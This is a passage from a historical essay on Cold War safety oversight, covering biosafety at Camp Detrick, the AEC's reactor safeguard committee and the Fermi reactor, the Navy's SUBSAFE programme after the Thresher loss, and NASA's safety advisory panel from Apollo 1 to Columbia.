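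So both improvements probably mattered, cabinets more against brucellosis and vaccination more against tularemia. Barbeito and Kruse report in *A History of the American Biological Safety Association* that at a 1960 conference, Detrick's own safety staff credited better experimental vaccines with the drop in illness. Changes in how much work the camp did on each disease could also explain part of the pattern.

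### What the director could refuse

Wedum had the authority to stop an operation. His report describes the "hard choice" between using that authority and letting the operation go on infecting people when he knew how to prevent the infections.

Wedum dealt with this by treating old and new work differently. He would tolerate some existing hazards as long as there was a definite hope of fixing them, but he would not agree to new hazardous work unless adequate protection was in place from the start. By July 1953 this rule was blocking important parts of three new research programmes, and he warned that every new hazardous programme would face the same obstacle.

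This was a shrewd way to use a veto during an arms race. Closing a working laboratory would have disrupted the work of people who already had staff, schedules and superiors waiting for results. Refusing a new project was less disruptive, and it gave the project's backers a reason to help get the safety equipment built. The summary of his report doesn't mention any operation that he closed, so the refusals are the better evidence that his authority was real. However, they come from his own account, which he wrote to superiors from whom he wanted more staff.

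The drawback was that people in the oldest buildings still faced the greatest risks. One piece of wartime test equipment was too worn to repair, and its leaks infected two people in 1953. Wedum acknowledged that each infection in the poorly equipped buildings carried a risk of death.

### Too few engineers

By then the safety division usually knew what would make a building safer. Wedum said people were still falling ill in four buildings mainly because the camp's engineering division had too few staff to build and install existing types of equipment. Hiring outside firms was difficult because their workers would have needed a course of vaccinations and might still have become infected.

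The shortage affected maintenance too. The electrical filters that cleaned the air leaving some buildings needed inspecting every two weeks and cleaning every month, and the engineers could not keep up. In tests, the filters caught 65% to 78% of particles instead of the 85% they were designed to catch. In several of the buildings that handled more infectious material, the camp added glass-fibre filters behind the electrical ones. These caught 99% of the test bacteria and did not need such frequent maintenance.

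The safety staff were stretched as well. Wedum listed routine checks in infectious buildings and inspections of new buildings among the things they were not doing well enough. He planned to drop their formal bacteriology courses unless he got more people. At the same time, the programme was turning to more infectious and more disabling diseases, which he said "seriously threatens our safety program".

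Wedum thought supervisors were improving, but he still found some who failed to enforce the rules and some "passive resistance to safety". One of his section chiefs, Morton Reitman, wrote that the supervisor's attitude mattered more than anything else in preventing accidents. Reitman thought many newly promoted young men were careless because they had not lived long enough to understand what a serious illness does to a person. According to Young, Wedum later said that medical researchers were generally more reluctant than engineers or chemists to let a safety programme examine their work.

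A veto could keep a dangerous project from starting, but it could not supply needed engineers or make supervisors care about safety.

### Why the division got results

The safety division belonged to the laboratories it reviewed, as the Manhattan Project's health physicists had. Although it was not independent, it changed how people worked.

Infections were easy to count, which helped the safety division. After the war, Detrick's doctors assumed at first that any illness might have come from the laboratory, so they missed fewer cases than the wartime hospital had. Wedum could then show his superiors how many people were falling ill from work in each building. Barbeito and Kruse report that by 1957 the staff knew they would not be punished for reporting an exposure, which must have made the counts more complete.

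Infections also hurt the weapons programme. Trained microbiologists were scarce, and a case of brucellosis could keep one off work for half a year. Protecting them therefore helped the programme itself, just as fixing the cracks in the Liberty ships had helped the shipping effort.

The reviewers also helped to design and test the cabinets, so when they objected to a dangerous method they could often offer a safer one. The shipyard health consultants had recommended fans and respirators too, but nobody had made it their job to check that the yards installed them.

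Better protection also let Detrick study more dangerous diseases. Wedum said openly that the revised weapons research needed the new equipment to go ahead. His division made the work safer for the people doing it, but deciding whether the work should be done at all was outside its remit.

Accidents could also be useful to the weapons researchers, who could learn things about human illness from an infected worker that they could not learn from animals. This resembles the conflict of interest behind the plutonium injections, although Detrick's safety staff were trying to prevent these infections.

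### Secrecy and the first death

In 1951 William Boyles died of inhaled anthrax, the first death from the work at Detrick. Wedum's report describes the case without naming him. Detrick's record with anthrax was still good, with only three infections since the war, including his.

Support staff were at risk as well as scientists, and according to Young, their jobs were far riskier than most of them knew. Sherwood Davis, who washed glassware in the laboratories, went into the camp hospital in November 1950 with a fever of 104°F (40°C). He was one of more than 145 workers with confirmed infections between 1943 and 1950.

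The camp's secrecy rules also covered workers' bodies. The camp prohibited researchers from giving blood, and they were supposed to sign a document letting the Army bury them in secret if a germ from the laboratory killed them.

People in Frederick had no way to judge the precautions that were meant to protect them. In August 1946 contamination was found in treated sewage from one of the treatment plants, and tests showed that at least four of the plant's eight heat exchangers were leaking. There is no record of an outbreak in the town, but Vogel doubts that anyone would have noticed a smaller failure.

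At least one infection spread beyond Detrick's workers. The National Research Council said in 2010 that no community infections from the work had been reported, but Wedum's report includes a woman who caught Q fever, another livestock disease, without having worked at Detrick. Her husband worked in the virus laboratory but had not been ill himself. Another man's wife apparently caught psittacosis, or parrot fever, from him and went into hospital five days after he came out. The Army kept the report secret until December 1979.

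### Into civilian laboratories

The division's methods became public much sooner than its records. Wedum published a paper on safer ways to measure out liquids in 1950, and over the next few years his staff wrote in scientific journals about air filters, hazardous blenders and the germs that ordinary laboratory tasks released.

In April 1955, 14 people from Detrick and two other Army sites, all of whom needed secret clearance, met to compare notes at the first Biological Safety Conference. Barbeito and Kruse, who both worked for Wedum, say his division then had 25 to 30 people and was the largest biological safety organisation ever assembled, although it had been about three times that size in 1944. The first outsider, from an Agriculture Department laboratory, attended an unclassified session in 1957. By 1966 universities, hospitals and private companies were taking part, according to a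 later instalment of Kruse and Barbeito's *A History of the American Biological Safety Association*.

Civilian scientists did not always welcome the new methods. At the 1971 conference, one of Wedum's former section chiefs reported that many employees at laboratories doing cancer research for the government found the safety cabinets too restrictive.

The conferences led to a professional association, and from the 1970s American health agencies wrote guidelines that matched a laboratory's precautions to the danger of what it handled. These became the four biosafety levels that laboratories use today. Hawley (2023), a biosafety specialist, told a congressional committee that the field originated in Wedum's work at Detrick.

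## The committee that reviewed America's first reactors, 1947 to 1957

The safety staff at Camp Detrick learned from infections. The scientists who reviewed America's first nuclear reactors had to judge dangers that nobody had yet seen, and they hoped never to learn from accidents, because one bad accident could endanger a whole city.

In June 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) set up the Reactor Safeguard Committee, an advisory panel of part-time outside experts, to examine each reactor and report on its hazards. Congress had created the AEC in 1946. Its main job was to make weapons, and rivalry with the Soviet Union made this urgent. The AEC also owned the reactors, so nobody else was responsible for checking them. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) tells the committee's story from the agency's files. Mazuzan and Walker were historians at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission,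 which inherited the AEC's safety work, but they write that it placed no restrictions on them.

The physicist Edward Teller, who had worked at Los Alamos during the war, chaired the committee for six years. Friends who wanted faster progress called it the "Committee for Reactor Prevention" and joked that Teller worked in the AEC's "Brake Department".

### Accidents on paper

Engineers usually make machines safer by trial and error. Teller thought this was unacceptable for reactors. A badly made car might kill up to ten people and a badly designed aeroplane 150, but a reactor could spread radioactive material over a city, so the trials "had to be on paper".

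The committee asked the designers of each reactor to imagine the worst possible accident and to design equipment that would prevent it. Its members then tried to think of a worse one, and if they found a plausible accident the designers had missed, they judged the analysis inadequate. The first engineer on the committee objected that safeguards should rest on experience rather than theory. He resigned after one meeting, citing other duties.

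By 1951 the AEC required a written hazards report for every new reactor. Designers had to list the known dangers, show the calculations behind their precautions, and estimate how much radioactive material a failure would release. They also had to describe the local population, weather, water and earthquake risk. The designers, who knew the reactor best, did most of the work, so a few part-time consultants could review each report. But this method could miss dangers that neither the designers nor the reviewers thought of.

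### The exclusion radius

Since prevention might fail, the committee also wanted reactors to be a long way from people. By 1948 it had a rule of thumb for the exclusion area, the land around a reactor that the operator had to control:

exclusion radius in miles = 0.01 × √(thermal power in kilowatts)

Thermal power is the heat a reactor produces, roughly three times the electricity a power station gets from it. For a reactor of 50,000 kW, the square root is about 224, so the radius is about 2.2 miles. For 1,000,000 kW, the square root is 1,000 and the radius is 10 miles. The area of land is proportional to the power, so it grows from about 16 square miles to 314.

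The rule assumed that half of the reactor's fission products, the radioactive fragments left when atoms split, would escape in a cloud. It allowed for the weather and the time needed to evacuate, but someone at the boundary would still receive 300 roentgens, as much as the Manhattan Project had allowed a worker over 3,000 days. People beyond the boundary could therefore still be in danger, and the committee relied on good design to make such an accident very unlikely.

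The committee called the land beyond the exclusion area the hazard area. People could live there, but the committee did not want it to contain big towns or important industries. It gave no formula for the area's size, which depended too much on the local wind, water and ground.

When the committee first met, Hanford's plutonium reactors were already running and had their own safety group, dating from the war. Like the other early government reactors, they had no building designed to contain a radioactive release, so the site's isolation was the public's main protection.

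### From Chicago to Idaho

In 1948 the committee considered a 30,000 kW materials-testing reactor that the AEC might build at Argonne National Laboratory's DuPage site, near Chicago. The rule of thumb gives a radius of only 1.7 miles for a reactor that size, but the committee considered much more than distance. *Supplementary Report to Reactor Safeguard Committee*, which Stuart McLain signed for the reactor's steering committee in about 1950, describes the Safeguard Committee's objections and reprints part of its original findings.

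The members met at Oak Ridge for two days in February. They saw no direct danger from a violent nuclear explosion and were more worried about heat. Fission products keep giving off heat after the chain reaction stops, so if the cooling water failed, the fuel could melt and release up to nine million curies of radioactive gas. The reactor had three independent water supplies, but the committee thought an accident or sabotage might cut off all three.

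The committee also worried about the chemical plant that would recover uranium from the used fuel. It thought leaks from the plant's waste tanks might endanger cities 50 or more miles away, but admitted it was guessing because it knew too little about the local water.

The designers returned in September with calculations and experimental results on the heat. By then the committee had decided the reactor would be unsafe at DuPage, and it did not act on the designers' recommendations. Later that year the AEC decided to open a remote testing station. It chose a site near Arco, Idaho, and construction of the reactor began there in May 1950. The nearest communities had a few hundred people in all, and the steering committee thought it could move them out temporarily without much difficulty. The designers had also added features to keep the fuel covered with water.

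The committee's objection evidently ended the plan for DuPage, but the documents don't establish that it was the AEC's only reason for opening the Idaho station. Formally, the committee could only advise, but in practice it had more power over government reactors. According to the foreword to an Oak Ridge National Laboratory report, the AEC required the committee's approval of a hazards report before anyone started a new reactor or modified an old one.

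### Steel instead of distance

Power companies could not follow the 1948 rule and stay in business. A station producing 1,000 megawatts of electricity would have needed an exclusion zone with a radius of about 17 miles, covering some 900 square miles of land. The companies also wanted to build near cities to save on transmission costs.

The solution came from General Electric's prototype submarine reactor at West Milton, New York, 25 to 30 miles from Albany and two neighbouring cities. Its designers enclosed the reactor in a large steel shell. A new reactor at Argonne then got a gastight concrete building. Nearly all later American power reactors had some kind of containment, a structure meant to hold in whatever escapes from the reactor. The exceptions were some gas-cooled reactors and a few experimental ones in remote places.

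Rogers McCullough, who chaired the successor committee, explained the reasoning with two fellow members, Mills and Teller, in the 1955 paper *The Safety of Nuclear Reactors*. They compared running a reactor to making explosives and a virulent poison under one roof, with the poison posing the greater danger to the public. A day after shutdown, a 250,000 kW reactor would still contain about 300 million curies of radioactivity and produce about 1,700 kW of heat, enough to melt the fuel if nothing carried it away. But in many designs an accident would probably cause little mechanical damage outside the reactor's shield, so a gastight building had a good chance of surviving it.

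The paper also argued that the public was owed more protection than reactor staff. The staff had knowingly accepted some risk, but people living nearby had not, and might not even know the reactor was there.

Containment made much smaller sites possible. In 1959 the AEC's staff proposed an exclusion distance of a quarter of a mile for reactors below 100,000 kW of heat. Under the 1948 rule, a 100,000 kW reactor would have needed 3.2 miles. The committee objected to fixing such distances. Containment buildings could leak, and there was no agreed way to calculate how much distance a given building could replace.

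### One agency, two jobs

In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors and told the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage the new industry and to regulate it. Members of Congress had considered creating a separate regulator but decided against it, partly because there were too few nuclear experts to staff two agencies.

The AEC's leaders felt strongly about the first of these jobs. Early in 1955 one of its five commissioners, the chemist Willard Libby, said the great hazard was that atomic power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

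By this time the Reactor Safeguard Committee had merged with a second panel, which had advised on reactor locations, to form the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The new committee soon had too much to do. It met seven times in about a year, while the original committee had met 20 times in six years. In April 1955 the AEC created a full-time staff to evaluate hazards, and soon put it in the Division of Civilian Application, which was also responsible for helping the industry grow.

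### The Fermi reactor

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a private group led by Walker Cisler of Detroit Edison, applied for a permit to build a reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, between Detroit and Toledo. It was to be a fast breeder, cooled by liquid sodium and designed to make more nuclear fuel than it used. Its backers named it after the physicist Enrico Fermi.

The AEC's small experimental breeder in Idaho had partly melted weeks earlier. Scientists had deliberately reduced its cooling, knowing it might melt. When it was time to shut it down, the operator misunderstood the signal and used the slow control rods. The chief scientist hit the fast control, but the whole accident took two seconds. Earlier tests had shown that, under some conditions, heating this reactor sped up its chain reaction, whereas heat should slow the reaction in a safe reactor.

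The advisory committee sent the AEC its opinion on 6 June. It had found no evidence that the Fermi reactor was unsafe, but said there was "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that it could run at Lagoona Beach without endangering the public. It wanted more experiments on how the reactor would respond to heat, and on whether melted fuel could collect into a mass that would restart the chain reaction and burst the building.

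The members disagreed about how likely those experiments were to settle the matter. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist and one of the optimists, put his confidence at about 95% and said some others were as low as 50%. But Brooks was uneasy about building such a large breeder without a close prototype. He wrote that new technologies always produced surprises, and that these could be "matters of apparently trivial detail".

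Meanwhile, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, was under attack in Congress for letting other countries get ahead in atomic power. On 28 June, before the AEC had decided whether to grant the permit, he defended himself by saying that the company had already spent $8 million and that he would attend its groundbreaking on 8 August.

The next day Thomas Murray, a commissioner who often clashed with Strauss, read the advisory committee's conclusions to the same hearing. Senator Clinton Anderson chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, and he demanded the full report. The AEC sent it with a request to keep it confidential, and Anderson's staff sent it back. The governor of Michigan also asked for a copy, but the AEC refused.

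The AEC argued that the report was one step in a continuing discussion and would mislead people if read on its own, and that advisers would be less frank if they expected newspapers to print their words. These concerns were reasonable, but they are less persuasive as reasons to withhold the report from the governor of the state where the reactor would be built.

On 1 August the commissioners voted three to one, with Murray against, to allow construction but bar the company from running the reactor until it had resolved the safety questions. Commissioner Harold Vance acknowledged that the AEC ordinarily issued a construction permit only once it was satisfied on safety, but said waiting might delay a very important programme. At Camp Detrick, Arnold Wedum had refused to approve new work on those terms. A reviewer who allows construction before the safety questions are resolved must be willing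 to reject a finished reactor that has cost its owners millions of dollars.

Despite the decision, the committee got some of what it wanted. The company agreed to run many of the tests the committee had asked for, and the AEC planned to expand its own research on breeders. McCullough told his colleagues that he didn't think the AEC had gone against their advice, and called the outcome "temporarily a happy solution".

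Politicians were much angrier, though not only about safety. Anderson and Strauss had been feuding for years, it was an election year, and many Democrats wanted the government to build power reactors itself. Three trade unions with members in the area challenged the permit, and one of their advisers privately described the case as a chance to expose Strauss. The AEC finally released the report in October.

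### How Congress made the reports public

Anderson wanted the advisory committee to have a legal basis, so that the AEC could not abolish or bypass it. He also wanted it to review every power reactor and publish its findings, and wanted a public hearing on every application. The AEC opposed all of this, saying it would make reports less candid and slow licensing.

Anderson got his reforms passed by attaching them to a bill that the industry needed. Private insurers would not cover the full cost of a major accident, and General Electric told Congress that it would stop work on a large power station in Illinois if the government did not cover the rest. The bill provided that cover, and the AEC wanted it badly enough to accept the reforms. The bill became law in September 1957 as the Price-Anderson Act.

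The insurance hearings also gave the public an estimate of what a bad accident could do. Brookhaven National Laboratory studied a hypothetical power reactor about 30 miles from a major city. In the worst case it considered, up to 3,400 people would die, 43,000 would be injured, and property damage would reach about $7 billion. Many experts refused to say how likely a large release was. Others gave estimates from one in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor per year, but the study warned that such numbers had "no demonstrable basis in fact".

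Representative Chet Holifield proposed going further by barring the AEC from licensing any reactor on which the committee had reported unfavourably. The House overwhelmingly rejected the idea, so Congress gave the committee's work publicity without giving it the power to block a licence.

It also left the AEC to regulate the industry it promoted. The AEC argued that a separate regulator would struggle to recruit good scientists and would lose touch with the laboratories. Congress did not separate the two jobs until the mid-1970s, when it broke up the AEC.

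### The 1966 meltdown

The Fermi reactor was finished and running on 5 October 1966, when a loose piece of zirconium sheet blocked the flow of sodium to part of the core and some of the fuel melted. No dangerous release reached the public.

Brooks's warning looks very good in hindsight, since a loose piece of metal is the kind of trivial detail he meant. The accident is weaker evidence for the committee's more specific fears, because heat did not send the chain reaction out of control and the melted fuel did not collect and burst the building.

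The accident doesn't vindicate the AEC either. The AEC's staff had predicted that the building could withstand the worst credible accident, but this accident was far too small to test that prediction. A single accident also can't show how close the region came to a disaster.

The accident supports the case for testing new designs somewhere remote first. If a prototype in Idaho had suffered a blockage like this one, engineers could have learned from it without worrying about Detroit. But the prototype might have had different loose parts, or none, so the full-sized reactor could still have failed in a way the prototype had not.

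### Advice without a veto

By 1957 the committee had existed for ten years without any formal power to stop a reactor. The AEC's chief lawyer credited the committee's strict criteria for the agency's "extraordinary reactor safety record", but he was defending his own agency, and too few reactors had operated for too short a time to prove much. The move from DuPage to Idaho is better evidence that the committee mattered, because there the committee changed a decision that developers cared about.

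The committee benefited from its membership, which included university scientists, chemical company staff, an insurance expert and a meteorologist. Most of them didn't depend on the AEC for their careers, and they were eminent enough that ignoring them was embarrassing. Because they worked part-time, they could stay in their own fields instead of becoming permanent officials of the agency they reviewed.

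Working part-time also had drawbacks. The committee had no laboratory and relied on the AEC and the companies for data. When the data did not exist, as with the Fermi reactor, it could only recommend that someone else fund the experiments. It also had to combine its members' differing views in a single letter, and the AEC's staff later disagreed with others about what the letter meant.

Publication gave the committee more influence than it had sought. Murray and Anderson made the Fermi report public, while McCullough opposed giving the committee's reports even to Congress. When he polled the members in late 1956, they agreed to hand over the ones Anderson had requested, but most did not want this to become routine. They had spent years trying to persuade designers in private, often successfully. This worked less well once companies had money at stake and the AEC's leaders were promising Congress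 quick results, and unpublished objections became easy to overrule.

Publication did not stop the committee from approving a reactor site it had reservations about. In 1958 it reviewed a small power reactor planned for the edge of Elk River, Minnesota. The applicant calculated that, in the worst credible accident, someone who stayed at the site boundary for eight hours could receive 4,800 rems to the thyroid. The head of the AEC's hazards staff said later that year that anything above 200 rems would concern him. The committee said it did not consider it desirable to put such a reactor so close to a growing community, but it approved the site on condition that the containment met its leakage limit and the operator acquired more land.

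## Submarine and spacecraft safety after the Thresher and Apollo 1 disasters

The committee that reviewed America's first reactors began work before any accident forced the government to act, but two other Cold War safety bodies were created in response to disasters. The US Navy set up its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, after the submarine *Thresher* sank in April 1963 with 129 people aboard. Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after a fire killed three astronauts in the Apollo 1 spacecraft in January 1967.

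Both accidents happened during the race with the Soviet Union, and both programmes continued. The Navy kept building nuclear submarines, and NASA landed people on the moon in July 1969. SUBSAFE reviewers could refuse to certify a submarine for unrestricted service, while the panel could only give advice.

### The loss of the Thresher

*Thresher* was the first of a new class of fast, quiet, deep-diving nuclear submarines. On 10 April 1963 it sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the north-eastern United States, killing 112 naval personnel and 17 civilians.

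Nobody knows exactly why the Thresher sank. Sullivan (2003), whose office had the final say on SUBSAFE's technical requirements, gave a congressional committee the Navy's best reconstruction in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. The Navy believes that at least one pipe joint failed and seawater flooded the engine room, where the crew could not reach the equipment they needed to stop the flooding. Spray short-circuited electrical parts, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. Compressed air should then have forced the water out of the ballast tanks and lifted the submarine to the surface, but excess moisture in the air system probably froze and blocked the pipes.

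The Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints that had to withstand the full pressure of the sea. During its last stay in a shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, which was new at the time, and 14% fell below standard. If the rest failed at the same rate, more than 400 joints were substandard. The inspectors could test joints only if the testing did not delay the ship.

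The Navy therefore had a way to measure the hazard, and an alarming result, but no rule required it to check the other joints before *Thresher* sailed.

### No record, no certificate

The Navy immediately limited how deep all its submarines could dive. It created SUBSAFE in June, less than two months after the sinking. In a recollection published by NavSource, Paul Sacilotto, who joined a Navy submarine office that spring, remembered colleagues putting the programme together under "immense scrutiny and pressure" while they were still looking for the cause. The Navy issued the first certification rules on 20 December 1963 and changed them 37 times over the next 11 years before turning them into a manual.

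SUBSAFE aims only to keep the sea out and to make sure that a flooding submarine can get back to the surface. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. For each submarine, engineers identify the structures and equipment that matter to those two aims, and the SUBSAFE rules apply only to them.

For the parts of a submarine that SUBSAFE covers, the Navy requires written proof of the work. Workers must record and sign for each weld, test and assembly, and the Navy keeps these records for the life of the submarine. Without them it will not certify the submarine, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done", as Sullivan put it. The records matter because nobody can judge a joint by looking at the outside of a pipe, and *Thresher* had sailed with more than 2,800 joints that the ultrasound inspectors had not tested.

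Officials review the evidence before a submarine goes on sea trials, and again before they clear it for unrestricted operations. Certification can lapse. Anyone who opens a certified system has to sign for the work and produce new evidence that they restored it properly. Crews and shipyards inspect critical parts at set intervals, in case age or use has weakened them.

Auditors check a sample of the records and equipment on each new or overhauled submarine. They also audit the organisations that do the work, including shipyards, the fleet and Navy headquarters, and watch some of the work in progress.

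By 2003, three separate parts of headquarters had to agree before a submarine got its certificate. A programme manager, responsible for cost and schedule, presented the evidence. A technical authority set the requirements and decided whether to allow exceptions. A safety and quality office checked that everyone had complied. Any of the three could stop the process until the others had resolved its concern.

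All these people worked for the Navy, so SUBSAFE was not independent of the organisation it reviewed. But the manager under pressure to deliver the submarine could not relax the rules. After the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compared the Navy's methods with NASA's and described this separation as crucial.

### Did SUBSAFE prevent losses?

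According to Sullivan, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, an average of one every three years. In the next 40 years it lost one, the *Scorpion*, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. At the old rate it would have lost about 13. The Navy had not certified the *Scorpion* under SUBSAFE, and by 2003 it had never lost a certified submarine.

The old average is a poor guide to the 1960s, though, because it goes back to the small, primitive submarines of the First World War. Between the end of the Second World War and the loss of *Thresher*, the Navy lost only two other submarines, the *Cochino* after a battery explosion in 1949 and the *Stickleback* after a collision in 1958. Counting *Thresher*, that rate would have brought six or seven losses over the next 40 years. Accidents had evidently become rarer before SUBSAFE existed, probably in part because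 designs had improved.

SUBSAFE probably would not have saved the *Cochino* or the *Stickleback*. Of the three postwar losses, only *Thresher* was the kind the programme was meant to prevent. At a rate of one such loss in 18 years, about two would be expected in the next 40, with roughly a one-in-nine chance of none. The absence of such losses is encouraging, but luck could explain it.

The loss of *Scorpion* doesn't settle the matter. Sullivan said the evidence pointed to a cause that SUBSAFE would not have addressed, but the cause is still disputed. If he was right, flooding like *Thresher*'s did not sink any of the Navy's uncertified submarines after 1963 either. Depth limits may have protected them. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the Navy restricted each submarine's depth and manoeuvres until it passed an independent recertification.

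No one can fully separate SUBSAFE's effect on safety from that of better design, because the programme sets design requirements. A board the Navy appointed to review *Thresher*'s design also recommended several improvements.

The evidence that SUBSAFE changed decisions is better. Before *Thresher* sank, inspections had to fit around the schedule. Afterwards, the Navy accepted limits on its whole submarine fleet during the Cold War, and a submarine without the right evidence could not return to full service. The limits also made it easier for the Navy to be strict, since a submarine waiting for its certificate could still go to sea and do some useful work. But *Scorpion* was still sailing uncertified five years after the sinking, which suggests that the Navy was slow to bring older submarines up to standard.

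### Complacency in the 1980s

By the mid-1980s, SUBSAFE had gone two decades without losing a certified submarine, and standards were slipping. The Naval Sea Systems Command, which runs the programme, ordered an evaluation of the whole programme in 1984 and created the independent safety and quality office in 1985. Sullivan's three-way division of authority therefore did not exist in that form for SUBSAFE's first 22 years.

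The new office's audits found problems, and several SUBSAFE components failed in service. A group of senior engineers then visited submarine facilities and found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success". Although the programme had been designed to be strict, people had begun to treat its standards as goals instead of requirements, much like the drift towards danger that Rasmussen described.

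The Navy caught the problem before another submarine sank, partly because it kept auditing itself. Sullivan said the Navy's review also gained urgency from the *Challenger* disaster in January 1986, when the space shuttle broke apart after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

The Navy works hard to keep the memory of *Thresher* fresh. In mandatory annual training, headquarters staff listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, and trainers remind them that people were dying as it happened.

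Remembering past disasters does not make up for a shortage of engineers, however. In 1998, facing staff cuts and an ageing workforce, the command began a recruitment drive. It hired more than 1,000 engineers, but so many others left that it gained only 300. Sullivan told Congress he still worried that it might not have enough people to oversee submarine construction and maintenance properly.

### The Apollo 1 fire

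In 1961 President Kennedy told NASA to reach the moon before the end of the decade. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board points out that NASA had 15 minutes of human space flight experience at the time.

NASA had little independent safety review. It had set up an Office of Reliability and Quality Assurance in the early 1960s, but the human space flight programme paid for it, and the office had disappeared from NASA's organisation charts by 1963. For the next few years, contractors and project offices assessed the risks of their own programmes in what the Board calls a "loose federation".

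There were warnings before the Apollo 1 fire. In December 1965 General Samuel Phillips, who directed the Apollo programme, sent North American Aviation, which was building the spacecraft, a harsh review of its delays, costs and poor workmanship. In the autumn of 1966 Hilliard Paige of General Electric wrote to NASA's spacecraft manager, Joseph Shea, about the danger of fire. Earlier American spacecraft had used pure oxygen without a disaster, but Paige warned NASA not to take too much comfort from that, because the first spacecraft fire might well be fatal.

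On 27 January 1967, Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown inside their spacecraft on the launch pad. The cabin contained pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, and many ordinary materials burn fiercely in those conditions. When a fire started, the pressure inside rose and held the inward-opening hatch shut. All three men died before rescuers could get in.

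NASA's review board reported in April. It could not prove what had started the fire, but thought an electrical fault was the most likely cause. It was much more certain about why the fire had been so deadly. The cabin held oxygen and a great deal of flammable material, the wiring and plumbing were vulnerable, and the crew had no quick way out. Nobody had recognised the test as hazardous, partly because the rocket had no fuel in it, and fire and medical teams were not standing by.

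A reviewer could have seen most of this without any new science. Engineers could have burned materials in a full-size model of the cabin filled with oxygen, as NASA did after the fire.

NASA then redesigned the spacecraft. It fitted a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, replaced much of the flammable material and protected the wiring and plumbing. On the launch pad, it filled the cabin with a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen instead of pure oxygen.

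Astronauts first flew in an Apollo spacecraft in October 1968, 21 months after the fire. But the redesign probably delayed the moon landing by much less than that, because other parts of the programme were late too. The Saturn V moon rocket first flew in November 1967 and the lunar lander in January 1968. NASA still landed astronauts on the moon five months before Kennedy's deadline.

### What the panel added

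Congress wanted safety oversight from outside the programme, so later in 1967 it created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel. The panel had nine members, up to four of whom could be NASA employees. It could examine safety studies, mission plans and how managers handled risk, with human space flight as its priority. It reported to the head of NASA and, like the reactor committee, had no authority to stop work. NASA's *Charter of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel* still describes its job as giving advice and recommendations.

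Congress also made NASA set up safety offices at its headquarters and its human space flight centres. These offices were not fully independent either, because their funding was tied to the programmes they were supposed to check.

After the redesign, 11 crews flew in Apollo spacecraft between 1968 and 1972 without a death. The panel can claim little credit for the changes that made this possible, because the review board had already reported and NASA's engineers were already working on the spacecraft when Congress created the panel. According to NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel Annual Reports*, the panel began issuing annual reports only in 1971, after the first moon landings. It may have given useful advice in private before then. In 1970, NASA also asked it to review the findings of the inquiry into Apollo 13, whose crew got home safely after an oxygen tank exploded on the way to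 the moon.

The panel had more time to influence the space shuttle, which first flew in 1981. In 1985 it told NASA to stop treating the shuttle, which was still experimental, as "operational", meaning ready for routine service. *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board cites the episode as an example of NASA's unwillingness to listen to outside experts. But the warning was about NASA's general attitude, and heeding it would not necessarily have led anyone to fix the rubber seal that failed.

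The panel could also be too reassuring. In 1996 it examined NASA's plan to hand most of the shuttle's operations to a single contractor and concluded that streamlining the programme had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, another review team found that cost-cutting was weakening NASA's control of risk.

When the panel did criticise NASA, its members were not secure in their positions. Dawn's *Dissenting aides were sacked by Nasa* (2003) relays a *New York Times* report that NASA removed five of the panel's nine members and two consultants after the panel warned that the shuttle faced safety problems unless its budget rose. Bernard Kauderer, a retired admiral on the panel, was so upset that he resigned. Some of those removed thought NASA wanted to suppress their criticism. NASA said it was making room for younger and more skilled members and that the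 decision had nothing to do with "shooting the messenger". Either way, the panel was in a weak position because the agency it reviewed could replace its members.

### Columbia and the resignations

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of foam had come off its fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. Foam had fallen off on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to regard it as a maintenance problem.

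CBS News' *NASA Safety Panel Members Quit* reports that the investigators found the panel lacked influence. Senators also criticised it for failing to spot signs of danger. Its chair, Shirley McCarty, said the members were very frustrated. They had recommended giving the shuttle a crew escape system and had wanted each flight's safety officer to be independent of the managers running the flight, but NASA had not been receptive.

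That September all nine members resigned, along with two other people who worked with the panel. McCarty wrote that this would give NASA and Congress "the freedom to revitalize the Panel", as quoted in NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel members resign* (2003). In November, NASA appointed nine new members under a new charter. According to its *2007 ASAP Annual Report* (2008), the panel began reporting quarterly in 2004, and a 2005 law required it to report annually to Congress as well as to NASA.

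Reporting to Congress makes it harder for NASA to quietly ignore the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel. But the panel cannot stop a launch, and it has had to keep raising some of the same concerns. Its 2025 report warned about NASA's workforce, budgets and technical authority, according to Taveau's *NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel Releases 2025 Annual Report*.

The Columbia investigators recommended an arrangement for NASA that was close to the Navy's. A separate engineering authority would have the power to set the shuttle's technical standards, decide on every exception and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

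Waivers were normal at NASA, while the Navy treated them as unusual. The shuttle programme listed 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, which meant it had accepted the risk and kept flying. More than a third of those waivers had gone unreviewed for ten years.

NASA had also reversed the burden of proof. In the Navy, a missing record was enough to hold up a certificate. Before the *Challenger* launch, worried engineers at Morton-Thiokol, the contractor for the shuttle's booster rockets, had to prove that the danger was real. Worried engineers had to do the same during *Columbia*'s last flight, when managers refused their request for photographs of the damage because the engineers could not show that the pictures were needed.

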